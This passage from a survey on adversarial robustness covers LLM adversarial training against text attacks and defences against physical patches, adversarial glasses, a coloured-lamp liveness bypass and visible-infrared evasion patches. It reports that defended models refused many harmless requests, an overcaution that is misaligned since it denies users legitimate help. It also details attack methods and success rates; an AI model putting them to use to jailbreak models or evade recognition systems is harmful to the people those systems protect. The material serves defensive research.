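|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5–70% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

By this measure, training on embeddings alone or on rephrased requests alone achieved little. Training on rephrased requests whose embeddings were also altered worked far better. This test also used only 40 requests, but the differences are too large for chance to explain. For Zephyr, the 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 30% for the 15% result and about 51% to 81% for the 67.5% result. The combination also cost less than training on embeddings alone (an estimated $11 compared with $20 for Zephyr) because it needed fewer steps.

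The result resembles the one for object detectors, where combining patches with faint pixel changes worked better than using patches alone. It also fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' account fairly well, because the combined examples were the least similar to the original requests and were closer to the examples from a text attack not used in training.

Training on altered embeddings covers only small changes to each request. For Mistral-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues limited each change to 0.05 times the average length of a token's vector. If two tokens have vectors of that length at right angles, replacing one with the other moves the vector by √2 times its length, or about 28 times the limit. Real text attacks are therefore far outside the range of changes used in training, as the glasses were, and a guarantee for that range would not apply to them.

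Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical explanation of why the method helps anyway. They study a much simplified language model that solves regression problems from *N* examples in its input, of which an attacker alters *M* by up to ρ each. They prove that its error is at most

$$O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

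where the σ values describe how strongly the embedding step stretches its input in different directions. A larger ε in training lowers the first term, so changes to embeddings can protect against changes to the input. But the inputs in this model are continuous numbers, not words, and a lower upper limit doesn't prove that the error itself falls. The second term also stays the same however large ε is.

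Fu and Wang also tested six real models. Training on embeddings cut the success rate of one text attack from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B, from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral-7B and from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama-2-7B. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still give the computation that text attacks require as the reason for working with embeddings.

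The protected models often became less useful. A judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers to an older model's 91% of the time before the training, but only 16% afterwards. Fu and Wang's improved method raised this to 29% with similar robustness. The models in *MixAT* also refused many harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Llama3-8B originally answered 98% of these, but only 48% after training on embeddings and 40% after the combined training. Some of the robustness therefore came from refusing more requests of every kind, which is a bad tradeoff for a chatbot that mostly receives harmless ones.

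## Defences built for patches and worn objects

Glasses, stickers and printed shirts change a small part of the picture by a large amount. Several defences exploit this pattern, but each depends on an assumption that an attacker may be able to violate.

| Defence | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle training | Trains the network on pictures partly covered by adversarial rectangles | Real objects affect the network much as the rectangles do |
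| Certified defence | Combines predictions from many partial views of the picture | The object fits inside a region of known size |
| Find and erase | Blanks out suspicious regions before recognition | The pattern looks unusual, and enough of the person remains without it |
| Liveness detection | Rejects photos, screens and masks | A fake face looks measurably different from a living one |

### Training on rectangles

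After finding that defences against small pixel changes did poorly against glasses, Wu and colleagues kept adversarial training but changed the attack used in it. The attacker places a rectangle anywhere in the picture and chooses the pattern inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r}\ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+M_r\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Here *r* is the rectangle's position, and $M_r$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere. For faces, ε was 127.5, half the range of a pixel value.

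Optimising a pattern for every possible position would take too long, so the software first slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture, five pixels at a time for faces, to find the position where the network does worst. It then optimises the pattern at that position only. The search still tries almost 2,000 positions per face, so Wu and colleagues also tested a faster version that uses the gradient to pick 30 candidate positions.

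The face network was trained with rectangles covering about 10% of the picture, and it resisted the glasses far better than networks trained with either defence against small changes. A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels and a square of 70 by 70 worked about equally well, so the shape doesn't have to resemble glasses.

The defence raised accuracy on stop signs under the sticker attack from 25% to 90.5%, compared with 42.5% for ordinary adversarial training and 62.5% for smoothing. The 90.5% is the best result from four versions that differed only in the number of optimisation steps, all tested on the same 40 signs. The other three scored between 79% and 88.5%. On ordinary traffic signs, the best version was 92.5% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the undefended network.

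Wu and colleagues also varied the size of a patch on face pictures. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Share of the picture covered | No defence | Trained on 100 × 50 rectangles | Trained on 70 × 70 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

The defence still protects against patches somewhat larger than those used in training, but protection drops sharply as patches get larger still. A patch covering a quarter of the picture can also hide much of the face, so its pattern may not cause the whole drop. All of these attacks were simulated.

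### Rectangle training on other face recognisers

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied rectangle training to five face recognition networks, each of which identified a face as one of 100 people. They drew three kinds of object onto the photos: glasses, forehead and cheek stickers that covered about 20% of the picture, and face masks with a 16-by-8 grid of colours. The grid is coarse because cloth can't hold fine print. Before the training, an attacker with full knowledge succeeded at least 94% of the time with every object on every network.

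After the training, the masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. VGGFace, the type of network that Wu and colleagues had defended, was more than 70% accurate against glasses and stickers but very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, the success rate of masks fell from 100% to 24%, but the training helped much less against glasses and stickers.

Size is a likely reason the masks were more effective than the glasses, given how badly Wu and colleagues' networks did against large patches. Finer control isn't the reason, since a mask's grid of 128 colours gives the attacker far fewer choices than the thousands of pixels on a pair of glasses. But size can't explain why FaceNet resisted masks better than glasses, so a developer who uses rectangle training has to test it on the actual network with each kind of object.

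Tong and colleagues found that keeping FaceNet's architecture secret protected it from sticker attacks far more than keeping its training photos secret. Attackers who knew only the architecture, and trained their own copy on other photos, fooled the undefended network 92% of the time. Those who knew only the training photos succeeded 1% of the time. Many products probably build on published architectures and so lack this protection.

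Even complete secrecy may not protect face recognition systems that compare embeddings. Glasses designed without any knowledge of the target defeated VGGFace 79% of the time and FaceNet 54% when the systems compared embeddings.

### A proof by counting votes

Training a model on attacks doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a better attack. Chiang and colleagues broke the then-leading practical defence against patches, cutting its accuracy on ImageNet to 14%, and proposed the first certified defence against them. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a simpler proof that also works on larger images.

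One defence uses a classifier that looks at one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time, with everything else blanked out. The classifier produces one vote per band, and the answer with the most votes wins. A patch can change only the votes from the bands it touches. If the patch is *m* pixels wide and each band is *s* pixels wide, it touches at most *m* + *s* − 1 bands.

If a picture is 32 pixels wide and a band 4 pixels wide starts at each column, wrapping around at the edge, there are 32 bands and each casts one vote. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. If 25 bands vote for "stop" and 7 for "speed limit", the patch can turn at most 8 votes from "stop" to "speed limit", and "stop" still wins by 17 to 15. If the vote had been 23 to 9, the same patch could have reversed it to 15 to 17.

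Every vote that changes sides costs the leader one and gives the rival one, so the lead has to be twice the number of bands the patch can touch:

$$n_{\text{leader}} - n_{\text{rival}} \ge 2(m+s-1)$$

(The leader needs one more vote if the rule for breaking ties favours the rival.)

The proof holds for any pattern in any position, as long as the patch takes up no more than a set area of the picture. Unlike randomized smoothing, it sets no limit on how strong the change may be, so it covers a bright, high-contrast sticker as well as a faint one. It also covers printing errors, since they only alter colours inside the patch, but not a shadow or reflection that extends beyond the patch.

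The drawback is that each vote uses very little of the picture. Levine and Feizi certified a correct answer for 57.6% of the small photos in CIFAR-10 against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and the classifier was 83.8% accurate without an attack. For patches of 42 by 42 pixels on ImageNet, they certified 13.9% of pictures, and accuracy without an attack was 44.6%.

Vertical bands also work badly against glasses, which are wide and thin. On a face picture 32 pixels wide, frames that span 24 columns would touch 27 of the 32 bands. The required lead would be 54, which is impossible with 32 votes. Horizontal bands would do better, because frames 8 pixels high would touch only 11 of them, so a vote of 27 to 5 would be enough. But the network would have to recognise people from thin strips of face, most of which don't show the eyes.

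### How much of a picture the proofs cover

PatchCleanser, a later certified defence, hides only a small part of the picture. It uses a set of masks chosen so that any patch up to a given size fits entirely under at least one mask. If the classifier gives the right answer under every possible pair of masks, no patch up to that size can change the final result.

Ordinary classifiers often fail this requirement because they aren't trained on pictures with pieces missing. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of traffic sign pictures with one network and 4.8% with another. After the networks were trained to handle masked pictures, these figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, and accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

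The remaining pictures may still withstand an attack. When the researchers pasted adversarial patches onto the signs, the improved defence was 80.9% and 85.7% accurate. Those patches targeted the undefended networks, so a patch designed for the defence might lower accuracy further, but not below the certified level. The defence makes 666 predictions for each picture, which is a heavy computing load for a moving car.

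The permitted patches are small. They covered 2.4% of the picture in the traffic sign experiment, and *CertMask* (2025) uses 1% to 3% on ImageNet, in line with earlier work. Sharif and colleagues' glasses cover about 6.5% of a face picture, and a face mask covers much more. A developer can set a higher size limit, but then the defence's masks hide more of the face and fewer pictures qualify for a proof.

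Some certified defences guarantee only an alarm when a patch might have changed the answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested defences of this kind against actual patches and reports success rates above 80%. An alarm is enough for a phone, which can then require a passcode, but is less useful for a camera in a busy station, where somebody would have to find and stop the person who caused it.

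### Finding the patch and erasing it

A more common approach is to find the patch, paint over it and pass the cleaned picture to the ordinary detector. According to *IAP* (2025), a paper on less visible patches, recent defences of this kind search for regions that stand out. Some measure entropy, which is high where pixel values are hard to predict, and others use a separate network trained to outline patches.

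Earlier studies tested these defences with different attacks and detectors, which made their results hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* ran the same tests on 11 defences, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Its dataset contains 94,000 images, made by pasting 94 types of patch onto photos. The attacker knew everything about the detector but, in the main test, took no account of the defence.

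The table gives average precision for detecting people when the patches were meant to hide them. The last column is the lowest score against any attack on any detector.

| Defence | How it finds a patch | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Segmentation of the picture | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained on patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
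| LGS | Sharp differences between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Detector trained on patches | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Segmentation of the picture | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong hidden activations | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The two certified defences were tested separately. Among the nine in the table, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are nearly tied on the mean, but NutNet clearly leads in the worst case. It is also much more practical than PAD because it takes 71 milliseconds per picture instead of about 30 seconds. A camera that checks ten frames a second could run NutNet on every frame, but about 300 frames would pass while PAD processed one.

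Erasing suspected patches can also reduce a detector's precision. YOLOv7 was the most robust detector without a defence, with a precision of 65.1. NutNet lowered this to 63.7 and DIFFender to 56.5. When a detector already resists most patches, painting over parts of the picture may remove more useful detail than adversarial pattern.

How accurately a defence located patches was a poor measure of how well it worked. NAPGuard outlined patches far more precisely than NutNet, yet NutNet protected the detectors slightly better. A defence has to remove enough of the patch to stop the attack and leave enough of the person to detect, and it can do both with a rather inaccurate outline.

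The researchers also say that natural-looking patches get past most of the defences, and those defences did barely improve the scores. But two such attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, had left precision at 73.5 and 71.2 without any defence, so there was little room for improvement. With NutNet, precision was above 80 against both, higher than against any of the three more garish patches in the same comparison. Making these patches look natural seems to have removed most of their effect.

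Unfamiliar clothing patterns were a more serious problem. Against the pattern from the University of Maryland's sweater, precision with SAC was only 4.2. It rose to 71.3 after the researchers retrained SAC on their own collection of patches, which did not include that pattern. Adyolo improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 after the same retraining. Training on a varied set of patches can therefore make some defences much better against a new patch, but not all of them.

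### Printed patches and a phone camera

For the physical test, the researchers printed 30 of the patches and took 540 photos with an iPhone 16 Pro. They placed the patches 3, 6 and 9 metres away, under five levels of light and at angles from straight ahead to fully sideways. That averages 18 photos per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle.

The rankings were mostly the same as in the digital test. The main exception was PAD, which often removed the people along with the patches. This problem was not apparent from its strong digital score, so buyers have good reason to test such a product on photographs of real patches first.

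The patches weakened with distance, and average precision rose from 60% near the camera to 85% at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A camera above a door or gate would normally have this view.

### Attackers who plan for the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence finds patches can try to make one that it won't find. LGS, for example, looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. If *s*(*p*) is the detector's confidence that a person wearing pattern *p* is present, the attacker can minimise

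$$s(p) + \lambda\,TV(p)$$

where the second term is the total variation penalty used to make patterns survive printing. A smoother patch may be less powerful, but LGS is less likely to erase it. Attackers who want printable patches may do this without even thinking about LGS.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass most of the defences. SAC was easy to defeat. NutNet, which ranked first in the main test, was more vulnerable to these attacks than DIFFender, which ranked last. DIFFender's generative model adds randomness that makes the attack harder to optimise.

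PAD held up best. The researchers attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients difficult to compute. That difficulty is weak evidence of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned against relying on such defences in their 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. An attacker can also work without gradients, as Kaznacheev and colleagues did for their forehead patch. PAD would slow such an attack, since 10,000 trials at 30 seconds each would take about three and a half days on one machine, but an attacker could wait or rent more machines.

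The resistance of Jedi and Zmask seems more trustworthy. They look for high entropy and unusually strong activations, and the researchers say that a patch without these properties has much less effect on the detector, so an attacker can evade them only by making the attack much weaker. But both defences did poorly in the main test, so a developer who wants their more dependable protection against careful attackers has to accept weaker protection against careless ones.

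Certified defences avoid this problem as long as the patches stay within the permitted size and number. The benchmark tested two of them, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, against one attack that took no account of the defence. With a single patch and the YOLOv3 detector, they scored 68.5 and 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet and 32.2 without a defence. NutNet did much better in this test, but the test left out attacks designed to get around the defence, which certified defences are meant to withstand. ObjectSeeker also becomes very slow when there may be several patches, because it has to consider every combination of positions.

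### Checking for a living face

Liveness detection is designed to catch a different attack, in which somebody holds up a photo or a screen. A person wearing adversarial glasses has a live face, so there is no obvious reason it would reject them, although it may detect the paper or plastic.

The liveness check is usually a neural network too, and attackers can target it. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* describes an attack in which the attacker holds up a printed photo of an enrolled person and a coloured lamp makes the photo pass for a living face. The lamp is therefore mainly useful for impersonation rather than for disabling the entrance. The lamp and a tripod cost less than $38.

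The photo had to pass a liveness check, a picture-quality check and the face match itself. In ordinary light, the liveness network accepted 7% of the printed photos. With the lamp and camera in the best positions, it accepted 96%, and the overall success rate was 88%. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue, and can find them from the network's yes-or-no outputs. In simulation this took about 24,000 queries on average, but the same few colours worked on many faces, so later attackers could reuse them.

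Two commercial products did much better. The researchers showed them 500 photos taken under randomly chosen colours, and the products' liveness checks accepted 10.6% and 3.2%. One reason is that the picture had to include the area around the face, which revealed the edges of the paper. One product was also so sensitive to lighting that it often rejected the photos before the liveness check. Simple requirements for a usable picture may protect a system better than a more advanced network.

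Still, these rates probably understate the risk, because the researchers couldn't search for the colours that worked best on each product. Even a 10.6% chance of success per attempt becomes a 67% chance of at least one success over ten independent attempts, so limiting attempts matters here as well.

The researchers also tried ten existing defences on the network they had attacked in the laboratory. The network still misclassified 51% of the coloured pictures after adversarial training against small changes, and 40% with randomized smoothing. Training it on coloured light reduced the error rate to 19%. But when the attacker searched for new colours against the retrained network, the attack succeeded 85% of the time in simulation, though it needed more queries.

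Newer liveness checks generalise better to fakes they haven't trained on. InsightFace's *July 2026 Face Detection Papers* (2026) describes one, CPG-PAD, with an average error of 2.08% when trained on several datasets and 5.33% when trained on only one. This error is the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of living faces rejected.

An average like this can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test uses 95 replayed videos and 5 photos under a coloured lamp. A check that rejects all the videos but accepts all the photos accepts only 5% of the fakes, yet anyone with the right lamp can defeat it. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these checks, testers therefore report accepted fakes separately for each type of fake.

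A system can also ask the person to respond to something unpredictable. In a proposal by Ismail Kably, the user watches a target that moves and changes brightness, and the system checks whether the eyes follow it and the pupils react at the right moments. A computer-generated face would respond late because it takes time to draw the response. InsightFace reports that, with an extra delay of 25 milliseconds, a real response scored higher than a fake one 72% of the time after one round and 97% after ten. With no extra delay, the test did no better than guessing. These results come from a simulation, and nobody has yet tried the method on people.

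### Adding an infrared camera

Adding a second kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, should make an attack harder, because the sensor may not detect a pattern printed in ordinary ink. Suppose a shirt hides its wearer from an ordinary camera in 60% of frames, and a separate device hides the wearer from a thermal camera in 50%. If the system reports a person whenever either camera finds one, and the cameras fail independently, the wearer stays hidden in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of frames.

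Infrared helps against many fakes. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, found that most became less effective when the system compared a near-infrared picture with an ordinary stored photo. Replayed videos, ink-jet prints and masks all matched the person they imitated less closely. Laser-printed photos, however, became more effective, so an attacker might only need to switch from an ink-jet printer to a laser printer. Idiap attributes the laser prints' increased effectiveness to the way toner reflects near-infrared light.

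Attackers can also design for infrared. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) presents a patch against near-infrared face recognition systems. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-Modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a single patch that attacks visible and infrared sensors together, with success rates of 73% on YOLOv3 and 69% on Faster R-CNN. When one object targets both sensors, their failures are no longer independent, and the 30% in the example could be far too low.

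The way a system combines its visible-light and infrared sensors also creates vulnerabilities. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* explains that a system can merge the pictures themselves, the hidden activations or the final detections, or run two separate detectors. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks detectors that fuse the two sources inside the network. These detectors rely on a person appearing in the same place in both pictures, so the attack shifts the infrared evidence away from the visible person. Two separate detectors wouldn't have this weakness.

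The strongest results against systems that combine ordinary and infrared cameras come from *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a July 2026 paper by Yu, Ni and colleagues. Their attack, VIPatch, uses a face mask with a colour gradient against the ordinary camera and a sticker resembling a plaster against the infrared one. InsightFace reports that in physical tests VIPatch prevented these systems from detecting the face 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the detectors. In very bright light, its success rate against the visible-light detectors fell to 80%.

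Part of this effect may come from covering the face, so a fair test would compare the attack with a plain mask and an ordinary plaster. Because the attack stops the system from finding a face, it can help someone avoid a surveillance watchlist, but it won't open a door that requires a recognised face.
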